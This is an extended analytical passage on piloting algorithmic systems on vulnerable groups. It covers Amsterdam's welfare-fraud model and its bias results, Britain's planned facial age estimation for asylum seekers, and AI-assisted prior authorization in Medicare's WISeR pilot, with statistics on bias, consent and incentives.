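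In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past cases, 400 involve people with a non-Western nationality and 600 involve people with a Western one. Staff labelled 240 of the first group (60%) and 270 of the second (45%) as worth investigating, or 51% overall. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, 204 of the 400 non-Western cases would carry it, so each of the 240 gets a weight of 204/240, or 0.85. The non-Western cases without the label get a weight of 1.23. In the Western group, cases with the label get a weight of 1.13 and those without it get 0.89. After weighting, 51% of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to associate features common among migrants with fraud.

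Amsterdam's adjustments followed this pattern. On the shadow-test applications, they gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as expected from the arithmetic above. The city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared relatively worse after the change. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

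Ionescu and colleagues studied this kind of side effect in simulations, with 3,000 repetitions for each combination of group size and underlying rate. Reweighting narrowed the gaps between groups partly by flagging fewer people in the group with the higher rate. When that group was a minority, the share flagged fell from 12.6% to 11.1%. The researchers had medicine in mind, where fewer flags mean more missed patients. In a fraud check, being flagged is the burden, so the same change spares the minority and shifts investigations to everyone else. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point, so an official who looked only at accuracy would not notice the shift.

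They also caution that such corrections may be less predictable when a model does not use the group itself as an input. Smart Check did not use nationality, so reweighting could only act through features associated with it. If those associations changed in the next year's applications, the correction would be too large or too small.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's own accounts give an April start. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%, according to the city evaluation cited in Çapkurt's 2025 article on legal protection against risk profiling, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*. At their usual rate of about 7%, caseworkers would have flagged about 110. Staff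 could clear people with the checklist, so not all 408 were investigated. Lighthouse Reports still found that investigations rose, although the purpose had been to reduce them.

The bias had also turned round. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform that carries the project's history, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The disagreement is hard to settle because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no comparison group of applications from the same months. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application in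 parallel, but Çapkurt describes staff checking applications the model had already flagged, which fits Lighthouse's version.

The model probably flagged so many applicants because half the cases in its training files were suspect, which made its threshold too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this simply by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

### Whether the reversal could be chance

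The pilot's gap between men and women in wrong flags could easily be due to chance. Lighthouse Reports' article gives the pilot's gaps as percentages, without the number of applicants in each group, but the totals allow a rough check. If men and women made 791 applications each and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% gap would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men. If the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. With equal numbers of applications, about 315 of the 408 flags would have to be wrong for the gap to be statistically significant by the usual test.

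The article describes the false positive share in the pilot as substantially higher for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants, but does not give the size of the gap. With two equal groups and half the flags wrong, the pilot had only about an even chance of detecting a 30% gap, the size that had prompted the reweighting. So unless the new gap was larger than the old one, chance could explain it too.

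Reweighting may also have overcorrected because the people who applied in 2023 differed from those in the old files. But the city had not reweighted by sex, so overcorrection does not directly explain why the gap between men and women reversed. The new pattern may instead reflect staff judgment, since it matches the caseworkers' own pattern and city employees decided which flags were wrong.

The pilot did not show that the reweighted model was fair, and it was too small to show that the model's bias had reversed. The city's evaluation found the bias analysis inconclusive. Under the same assumptions, the city would have needed about 5,500 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% gap between men and women. That is roughly a year's worth at the pilot's pace, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months. But at the pilot's rate of flagging, a year of live testing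 would have produced about 1,400 flags.

### What applicants could refuse

The city told people about Smart Check on the application form and let them opt out, but none of the 1,582 applicants did. In the Nairobi trial, where researchers asked each patient for written consent, about 3% declined. If as many as one in 500 of Amsterdam's applicants had been inclined to opt out, at least a few probably would have.

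Nobody opted out, but that is poor evidence that everyone agreed. People applying for welfare need money soon, and some may not have read the notice. Others may have feared that opting out of a fraud check would look suspicious. An opt-out protects people less when the office running the check also decides their income than it would in a shop or a survey. The city could have asked someone outside the welfare office to explain the choice, and promised in writing that investigators would never learn who had opted out.

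Çapkurt also found it unclear whether people the model flagged learned why. Dutch courts expect an authority to be able to explain why it selected someone for a check. Without an explanation, a person who suspected a mistake would have had little basis for challenging it.

### The council that said no

The city consulted applicants' representatives through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and advocates. Staff presented the plan in late 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and the Council was still opposed after two more meetings. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The Council said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.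 It also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control over such systems.

The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. De Koning thought the Council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be so, but people with good reason to fear a system can still judge well whether to test it on people like themselves. Consultation improved the model but gave the Council no power to refuse the pilot. The elected city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

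### Why the city went ahead

The city's reasons appear in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, part of a public list of government algorithms. Its analysis showed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The model would also choose cases better, so fewer people would face a needless investigation, and fewer would receive money that they later had to repay. In internal documents the city predicted that it would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. (Çapkurt is now the Commission's vice-chair.)

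The best of these arguments is that the caseworkers were biased too, so leaving them in charge would also harm people. If a tested model led to fewer wrongful investigations, applicants stood to gain from it, which would satisfy the Belmont Report's benefit test. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, did not accept that this justified the risk. He warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a tool would use similar data on similar people, and anyone it flagged wrongly would receive an unnecessary letter.

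### A responsible test, or an avoidable burden

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. On one reading, this is how testing should work. The city looked for bias, found signs of it and ended a project that had cost about €500,000, against the wishes of some of its staff. The pilot therefore passed the hardest of the four questions for most pilots, which is whether a bad result can stop the system.

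Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare-fraud model, which used 315 variables, flagged vulnerable groups more often. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city investigated thousands of high-scoring recipients and ended the benefits of hundreds. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that a close look at the variables could have exposed the bias against migrant mothers before anyone used the model.

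Doing better than Rotterdam is a low standard, though. On the other reading, Amsterdam could have learned most of the live pilot's lessons without exposing anyone. If the city had scored new applications in the background, it would have seen the excess of flags within weeks, since counting flags requires no investigations. It could also have checked the reweighted model for bias in a second shadow test. The city had good evidence of fairness only on applications more than a year old, and its first shadow test had just shown how easily a model could go wrong on new people.

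A comparison group would also have helped. If caseworkers had kept screening a random half of the applications, the city could have compared the two methods over the same months, and the model would have flagged about 200 people instead of 408. The smaller sample would have made gaps between groups harder to detect, which is another reason to look for them in a shadow test first. Some things need a live pilot, such as checking whether staff use the checklist properly or simply trust the flag, but a few hundred applications might have been enough after a shadow test that found no problems.

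The second reading is more persuasive about the pilot, but the first is more persuasive about the decision to end it. The city tested responsibly until the spring of 2023, then went in one step from testing on old files to testing on every new applicant.

It also had no agreed limit on how much bias it would tolerate. Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt points out that nobody ever can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. If the city had set a limit in advance, such as no group's false positive share exceeding another's by more than a fifth, it could have calculated how many applications it needed, and would probably have found that a few months of live ones were too few.

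### Back to the caseworkers

When the city dropped Smart Check, applicants went back to a process that, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare checks and has postponed it several times.

Other Dutch agencies have similar problems. An internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency for employees, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The agency's board had received the analysis the previous December.

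Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now, ahead of a legal ban (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). A ban would have prevented Smart Check from flagging 408 people. It would not have helped the women whom caseworkers wrongly sent for investigation, and Amsterdam measured that problem only because it was building a model to compare with the caseworkers.

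## Estimating the age of asylum seekers in Britain

Young people who cross the English Channel in small boats and ask for asylum depend on the state even more than Amsterdam's welfare applicants did. Many arrive without identity documents. If one of them claims to be under 18 and an immigration officer doubts it, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, must decide quickly whether to treat the person as a child or an adult. It plans to give officers software that estimates age from a photograph of the person's face, but only tests on similar people can show whether the software works for this group.

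### The decision officers make

Under Home Office policy, officers can treat someone as an adult without further checks only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age "significantly over 18". They refer anyone else whose age is in doubt to a local authority as a child, and social workers there often carry out a longer assessment.

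A child whom officers mistake for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and may face detention and forced removal, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. The child also loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at the asylum interview, according to Jha's *Classified Before Heard* (2026). The child has no right of appeal and can only seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether officials acted lawfully. Mistaking an adult for a child can put that adult in a school or care home with children.

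Officers already often mistake children for adults. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026, and officers first judged 43% of the people to be adults. Of those they judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. The true share may be higher, because a child who never gets a second assessment stays in the records as an adult. Jha cites an official inspection that looked at 29 people whom officers had treated as adults. Local authorities later decided their cases and found that 22 were children. People with strong claims are more likely to get a second assessment, so that sample probably overstates the usual error rate.

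### What an average error of 2.5 years means

Developers train facial age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know. The software turns each photograph into numbers and learns which patterns go with which ages. It does not check who someone is, unlike the phone software for which Google collected face scans.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and actual age:

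$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{estimated age}_i-\text{actual age}_i\right|$$

If the software estimates the ages of three 17-year-olds as 15, 18 and 22, it is wrong by 2, 1 and 5 years, so its mean absolute error is about 2.7 years. This measure ignores whether the estimates are too high or too low. Software that overestimated every 17-year-old's age by 2.5 years would have the same error as software that overestimated half of their ages and underestimated the other half by that amount. The first would classify all of them as adults, and the second only half.

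The Home Office's public guide, *Facial age estimation* (2026), puts the error of the best systems at about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. The lowest error on visa photographs of people of all ages has fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years since 2014. The figures come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the products companies submit.

### A launch date before the results

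The Home Office had spent years studying the use of bone X-rays and MRI scans to estimate age. In July 2025 the border security minister, Angela Eagle, announced that facial age estimation was likely to be the most cost-effective option. She expected to build it into the system during 2026, according to *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*, a report by the immigration law news service EIN.

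The tender had anticipated that testing would start on 2 February 2026, but the timetable slipped because choosing a supplier took longer than planned, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). In May the Home Office awarded the contract to Akhter Computers, with the German company Cognitec supplying the software. The contract is worth £322,000, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. The department planned trials throughout 2026 and use at the border from 2027.

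In a written answer of July 2026, a minister confirmed that internal trials of Cognitec's software were under way (UK Parliament, 2026). The Home Office had not yet decided how officers would see the result or how much weight they should give it. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review the testing and trial reports. An outside review is useful, but a laboratory that works only from reports cannot make up for people the trials left out. Jha described the testing as still in progress on 2 November 2026, and neither the trial results nor the laboratory's review appears to have been published by then.

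The Home Office also closed the body best placed to criticise the plan. At a meeting on 17 July 2025, officials told the Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee (AESAC) in confidence that it would close, according to its published minutes (AESAC, 2025). They cited the committee's cost and said ministers were no longer interested in X-rays and scans. Tim Cole, a medical statistician on the committee, told Lighthouse Reports he suspected the real reason was that members "would have been quite damning" about the software.

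The minutes only partly support him. Members had already discussed the Home Office's test report and raised concerns about its statistics. They offered to write a statistical review if policy officials formally asked for one. They also accepted that the technology had advantages, and their co-chairs saw compelling arguments from the officials about cost and about sparing children delay and further trauma. But they doubted whether the software would be useful, given the tests so far.

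### The leaked test and the supplier's record

The report that worried them was an internal April 2025 report covering seven products. The Home Office refused a freedom of information request for it, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate. Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy and published an analysis in June 2026.

The department had run the products on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. A smaller subset showed asylum seekers, and only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when officers usually question someone's age. The report mainly discusses the best-performing product, which may or may not be Cognitec's. That product tended to overestimate minors' ages, and on average it put 17-year-olds above 18. Its error for Sub-Saharan African males was double that for other groups. For Sub-Saharan girls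 under 18, the average error was 4.6 years.

Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group of asylum seekers whose age officials questioned in 2025. In July 2026, the minister answered a question about error rates by ethnicity, sex and country of origin, referring to "promising performance and accuracy" but giving no figure for any group.

Data on the product the Home Office bought are public because Cognitec submitted its software to NIST in April 2026. NIST uses several sets of American photographs. In one set, which immigration officers at the border took with a webcam, often in a hurry, the software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults. In another, which officials took with proper lighting during immigration interviews, it classed more than a third as adults. (Jha attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked report, but Lighthouse Reports calculated it from NIST's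 data.) Across all the sets, the software classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern Europeans of the same age.

These results are for one age and for American cameras, so the rate at a British port could be higher or lower. Cognitec replied that every product in NIST's programme shows such differences and that its own product's differences are low for its level of accuracy. If so, changing supplier would not solve the problem. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that rankings change with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold, so the Home Office cannot simply choose the product with the best average.

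### How a higher threshold helps

Shops that use this software often ask for proof of age from anyone it estimates to be under 25, to be safe. This threshold is called a challenge age, and the Home Office could also set one.

The table below roughly illustrates the effect using two imaginary systems whose errors are normally distributed. System A has a mean absolute error of 2.5 years and is as likely to guess too high as too low. System B has the same spread of guesses but overestimates age by 4.4 years on average, so its mean absolute error is 4.6 years. The leaked figure for Sub-Saharan girls is the same, so System B resembles their case if most of the errors for them were overestimates.

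| Challenge age | 17-year-olds at or above it, system A | 17-year-olds at or above it, system B | 22-year-olds below it, system A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 86% | 10% |
| 21 | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 13% | 83% |

A challenge age of 25 would protect nearly all 17-year-olds if the software had no bias. This is the best technical argument for the plan, since officers only have to identify people "significantly over 18", not separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. But that threshold would put most 22-year-olds in the group that officers could not rule out as children.

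Lighthouse Reports found that a higher threshold increases the relative gap between groups. With a challenge age of 18, Cognitec's software was more than twice as likely to class a 16-year-old as an adult if the child was West African rather than Eastern European. With a challenge age of 24, it was more than ten times as likely. The ratio between the systems in the table also grows, from about 2.3 (86% against 37%) to about 26 (13% against 0.5%). But the gap between them falls from 49 percentage points to about 12, and both systems misjudge far fewer children. The growing ratio is a good reason to fix the bias, but not to prefer a low threshold.

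### Faces that old photographs do not show

In the leaked report, Home Office staff suggested that stress from trauma or travel may make asylum seekers look older, and that this appeared to affect the accuracy of age estimates. They could not test this properly because photographs from first encounters were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people, so poor estimates could have come from either the person's condition or the quality of the photograph.

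Photographs already on file are badly suited to measuring this distribution shift. Visa applicants can usually choose when to be photographed and have not just spent weeks travelling. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, lists undernutrition, illness, chronic stress and dangerous journeys among the things that can change a teenager's appearance, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*. A million more visa photographs, even of young people from Sudan or Eritrea, would not show those effects.

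A small study could separate the two causes. Staff would photograph each person with both the officers' camera and a good one, on arrival and again six months later. A difference in estimated age between cameras on the same day would show the effect of image quality, and a difference between dates with the same camera would show the effect of the journey. The study would not need anyone's true age, because it would compare each person only with themselves. If the estimates fell by three years after six months of food and sleep, the Home Office would know that the software should not be used on new arrivals. But the study could not show whether the later estimates were right.

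### Proving the real age

Measuring the software's errors requires knowing people's true ages, which usually cannot be confirmed for people without documents. Social workers' assessments are more careful than officers' quick decisions, but they are still opinions, so scoring the software against them would measure how often it agrees with social workers. The benefits office had the same problem with its caseworkers' past decisions. Some people later obtain a birth certificate or passport from home, but they may come disproportionately from countries with reliable registers, and many refugees cannot safely ask their own government for papers.

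Members of the advisory committee suggested comparing the software with DNA methylation testing, which estimates age from chemical marks on a person's DNA. They accepted that this would be far more expensive. It would also require a bodily sample from the young people whose consent is in question, and its estimates have errors too.

### Four ways to proceed

The Home Office was right to start with images it already held, because such tests expose nobody to a wrong decision, and the 2025 test still revealed a serious gap for Sub-Saharan Africans. But the images of first encounters covered only about 500 people of all backgrounds. If 50 of them belonged to one group and the software misjudged 40% of that group, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

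A better source would be the photographs officials took of people who arrived as teenagers, now have refugee status and have since proved their date of birth. With their permission, researchers could run the software on these photographs and compare its estimates with their true ages at arrival. Measuring an error rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 380 people from each group, and measuring it to within 10 points would take about 100. Recognised refugees can refuse more freely than new arrivals, but many will deal with the Home Office again if they apply for citizenship, so a university or charity should ask for their permission. The method would miss people whom officers wrongly judged to be adults and the government then removed, and these cases may include some of the worst errors.

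A shadow test at the border would show how well the software works with real cameras and new arrivals. But the test requires knowing the correct age of everyone in it, including people whom officers send away as adults and who may never be assessed again. Amsterdam's first shadow test had a similar weakness, because staff did not re-examine the applications that its model had passed.

The Home Office could fix this by promising everyone in the shadow test a social worker's assessment, which many would otherwise not get. If 17% of the people judged to be adults are really children, assessing 500 of them would find about 85 children in the wrong accommodation. The department would also need a rule that a social worker sees urgent cases the same day, for example when someone on the way to adult detention is estimated to be 14.

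Neither method shows how officers react to the software's age estimate. The Home Office could study this with closed cases in which the person's age has since been proved. Half the officers would get the estimate along with the file, and researchers would count how often it turned a right decision into a wrong one.

The last option is no trial at all, which is what Human Rights Watch wants. Without other changes, this would leave officers' errors in place, and the government recorded at least 326 children wrongly judged to be adults in the second half of 2025. Ordinary measures could reduce these errors without software. The official inspection recommended better training, interviewing and record-keeping, and more use of interpreters and social workers, and the Home Office accepted all eight recommendations. A fair pilot would therefore compare the software with the system as it would work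 after those changes, because that is the standard of care asylum seekers ought to receive.

Using the software without testing it on new arrivals would be worse than any of the four, because it would put the same young people at risk without producing a reliable count of the mistakes.

### What the Home Office has disclosed about consent

The 2.5 million images in the first test came from the Home Office's own operations, mostly from people applying for visas and residence permits. The department's guide mentions that a website may ask permission to scan a user's face, but it does not explain whether an asylum seeker may refuse. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025), a minister promised in October 2025 that "full information and guidance" would be available to people being checked "if and when" officers used the technology in live cases, but did not promise to ask for their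 consent. The July 2026 answer did not make clear whether the internal trials involved new arrivals.

In October 2024 officials still had to confirm whether the test plans needed clearance from the Home Office's ethics group, and whether data protection checks had been agreed, according to minutes published by AESAC (2025). By July 2025 members of the ethics group had met the scientists and the Home Office's biometrics team, and some members voiced concerns about how the department was validating the software (BFEG, 2025). In its web appeal *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026), the campaign group Foxglove accuses the home secretary of refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

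A young person at the border has strong reasons not to refuse a photograph. They may be in custody, they rely on the Home Office for a bed, and the officer asking may also decide whether to believe them. Refusal could look like an adult trying to avoid detection. In November 2025 the House of Lords debated a rule that would in effect presume people to be adults if they refused scientific age tests. According to Parallel Parliament's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill Debate* (2025), the government resisted the change because X-rays and MRI scans were not accurate enough to make such a rule compatible with human rights law. The debate was not about face scans, but because the government's objection concerned accuracy, a more accurate test could revive the idea.

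Consent raises a difficulty here that it did not in the earlier cases, because the person's age is in dispute. A child alone in a foreign country should normally have an independent adult to help them decide, while an adult can decide alone. Officials cannot tell which rule applies. The safe course is to treat everyone in the test as a child when seeking consent, and to give each person an adviser who does not work for the Home Office. Staff should also keep refusals out of the case file, so that the deciding officer never learns of them.

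The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, expects consent and transparency to be central to any use of facial age estimation, according to POST. That expectation should apply at least as strongly to asylum seekers as to people who want to use a website.

### The case for the software and the case against a trial

The Home Office argues that it has a legal duty to protect children and that its officers work under pressure with little information. An estimate would let officers test their judgement without an X-ray or scan. They would still make the decision, and would not use the software if they were satisfied that someone was a child. The department told Lighthouse Reports that people whose age was uncertain would "always be treated as children" until a further assessment.

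These are serious arguments, but having a human make the decision protects people less than it seems to. People tend to trust a computer over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias, and an officer with a queue of new arrivals has little time to question an estimate. The software also relies on the same evidence as the officer, the person's appearance. If hunger and fear have aged a 16-year-old, both may overestimate the child's age, and the officer may then take the software's estimate as confirmation.

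Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* objects to the trial itself. The group, together with Foxglove and 61 others, has asked the Home Office to halt the plan. It warns that pilots often lead to wider use, citing London's Metropolitan Police, whose trial of facial recognition grew over about a decade into widespread surveillance. It also fears that a tool first used to advise officers will end up making the decisions, and that other governments will copy Britain.

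One example does not show that pilots usually lead to adoption, and Amsterdam ended its pilot when the results were bad. But the worry is sensible, because an organisation that has bought software, trained staff to use it and announced a launch has reasons to continue that are unrelated to accuracy. The Home Office announced the plan, signed a contract and named 2027 as the launch year before the trials of the chosen product had finished. Ministers have always said the launch depends on the results. But the department has not published the error rate that would stop it, so outsiders cannot check whether a bad result would change the decision.

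A few commitments would make a pilot less likely to turn into adoption by default. The Home Office could publish the highest error rate it will accept for each group, including Sub-Saharan girls, and let its contract lapse unless the software meets those limits. The National Physical Laboratory could design the test, with a promise to publish the findings whatever they are. If the department will not accept such terms, the critics are right that asylum seekers should not take part, because their participation would mainly make a settled decision look better.

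### Whether better accuracy would satisfy the critics

Some critics might accept a better system. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium wants any use to be advisory, with independent validation, a child rights impact assessment and the benefit of the doubt for young people. A test that showed small, similar errors for every group would meet many of its concerns. The software would still need a wide margin, because even if its average error fell to one year, it would estimate that about a fifth of people on their 17th birthday were 18 or over.

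Other objections would remain even if the software worked equally well for every group. Jha mainly objects that it would be used before a young person's case has been heard, before a social worker is involved and usually before a lawyer is consulted. A more accurate tool at that stage could make officers more confident without giving the child a better way to challenge them. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology* reports a warning from the British Association of Social Workers that the software will lead to "major safeguarding mistakes". The association prefers assessment by social workers, who can consider far more than a young person's face.

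The software's effect on children depends on which decisions its estimates can change. Suppose officers judge 1,000 people to be adults and 170 of them are really children. If the software misjudges two-thirds of those children, as Cognitec's did with 16-year-olds in the American border photographs, it would class about 113 of them as adults and the other 57 as children. If officers had to call a social worker whenever the software classed someone as a child, 57 children would be better off and the other 113 would be no worse off than they are now. But officers might also use the software on people they would otherwise have treated as children because they were unsure of their age. A child misjudged as an adult could then be sent to adult accommodation, which the present rule would have prevented.

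The Home Office could limit the software to the first use, so that an estimate could only move a person towards being treated as a child. This would clearly benefit the young people who took part in testing. It would do little to "root out" migrants posing as children, the purpose the Home Office stressed in a November 2025 press release.

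## AI review of Medicare requests in six US states

Britain's asylum software is still in trials, but the US government already lets companies use AI to review treatment requests from Medicare patients. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The alternative, Medicare Advantage, uses private insurers, which often require prior authorization, meaning the doctor must get approval before treating the patient or risk not being paid. Traditional Medicare has rarely required this. In 2023 it required prior authorization for less than 1% of its spending on doctors' and outpatient services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

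On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington need advance approval for 13 kinds of treatment to be sure of payment. A private company reviews the requests in each state. The pilot runs until the end of 2031.

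About 6.4 million people in the six states had traditional Medicare in 2024, and 207,500 of them received at least one of the listed treatments that year, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Most recipients get treatments for pain, such as steroid injections near the spine. The list also includes implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal.

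CMS's reasons for choosing the states included geographic spread, the number of treatments and how easily it could compare them with states outside the pilot, all of which relate to the problem under study. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, said all six had chronically high use. But according to KFF, 24 of every 1,000 people in traditional Medicare in Washington received a listed treatment in 2024, compared with 43 in Arizona and 32 nationally.

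### From request to decision

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends the patient's records to the contractor, whose software and clinicians check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The contractor should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A clinician must review any request before the contractor refuses it. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.

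A doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval first. The contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor may not be paid. If the doctor requests approval, is refused and treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

Patients can therefore appeal only after treatment. Those whose doctors will not treat them without a promise of payment have nothing to appeal, and they depend on the doctor to resubmit the request.

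Contractors can also dismiss a request without considering the patient's medical need, for instance because the Medicare number is wrong. The contractor earns nothing from a dismissal, but the patient has to wait while the doctor starts again.

Doctors can be exempted from the reviews if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and the contractor approves at least 90% of them. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. A small practice that submits six requests a year cannot qualify, so its patients will face the reviews for longer than patients of a large pain clinic with the same approval rate.

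### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays contractors a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. For each refusal that stands, the payment is

$$\text{payment} = 0.25 \times B \times (1-d) \times q$$

where $B$ is the average amount Medicare recently paid for that treatment in the state, $d$ is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, and $q$ is a quality multiplier of 100%, 95% or 90%. If Medicare usually pays $1,000 and already refused 10% of claims, a refusal earns a contractor with a top quality score $225. An approval earns nothing.

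CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes safeguards against wrongful refusals. Besides requiring a clinician's review, CMS audits decisions and lowers the quality multiplier for inaccurate or late ones. The contractor loses its payment if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal, and it pays for reviewing each resubmission. CMS argues that this encourages contractors to get the first decision right.

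The safeguards reduce the incentive to refuse but do not remove it. Suppose a contractor wrongly refuses 100 requests worth $225 each, and doctors get 60 of the refusals reversed. The contractor keeps $9,000 for the other 40. If each of the 60 extra reviews costs $50, it is still $6,000 better off than if it had approved all 100 requests. When a refusal is reversed, the contractor only pays for the review and may get a lower quality score, because it would have earned nothing from approving the request.

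The quality multiplier does little to change this because its range is narrow. A contractor that falls from the top score to the bottom one loses 10% of its payments, which it can recover if the number of refusals that stand rises by a little more than 11%. CMS's power to withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot is a stronger deterrent, but it depends on CMS detecting the wrongful refusals.

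Medicare already pays its recovery auditors a share of the overpayments they find, but they check claims after Medicare has paid, so their income does not depend on blocking treatment a patient is still waiting for. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid according to the cost of their reviews.

None of this shows that any WISeR contractor has refused requests for profit. Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

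### How much treatment fell

The best evidence on the pilot's effects is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a large collection of electronic health records, to compare the pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 through the first half of 2026. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use of the other targeted treatments was nearly 20% lower. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

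Levin-Scherz, a physician, published the raw changes. The last column here follows from the other two.

| | Pilot states | Other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other targeted treatments | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Treatments CMS planned to include but has not | −2% | +5% | −7% |

The last row is a check on the method. If something other than the pilot were reducing treatment in these states, it would probably reduce the untargeted treatments too. The 7% difference in untargeted treatments was not statistically significant. If it reflects a real background trend, the pilot's effect on both groups of targeted treatments would be about 13%, which is still large for a programme in its first six months.

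The measured effect is probably also too small because, as Levin-Scherz notes, the records were not limited to people with Medicare. If half the injections went to people in traditional Medicare and nobody else's care changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among the people the pilot covered.

The figure for other treatments is less certain than the figure for injections, because Medicare sharply cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide on the day the pilot began. Spending per person on these products was almost five times higher in Oklahoma than in Ohio, so the cut may have affected some states more than others.

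Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". An unnecessary injection exposes a patient to some risk for no benefit, so fewer injections could be good for patients. But it could also mean that people in pain went without a useful treatment or got it later. Researchers could use health records to help distinguish these possibilities by tracking patients' opioid prescriptions, emergency visits and later operations.

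### Delays and refusals

The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026, and Senator Maria Cantwell's office published the results in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to get approval. The University of Washington's medical system reported waiting an average of 15 to 20 days for answers and had almost 100 patients waiting for epidural injections.

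The report also describes a 78-year-old retired mail carrier with severe back pain. In March, the contractor refused his request for an injection. He offered to pay for it himself but was turned down. The contractor approved the injection on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request, and he could then walk again.

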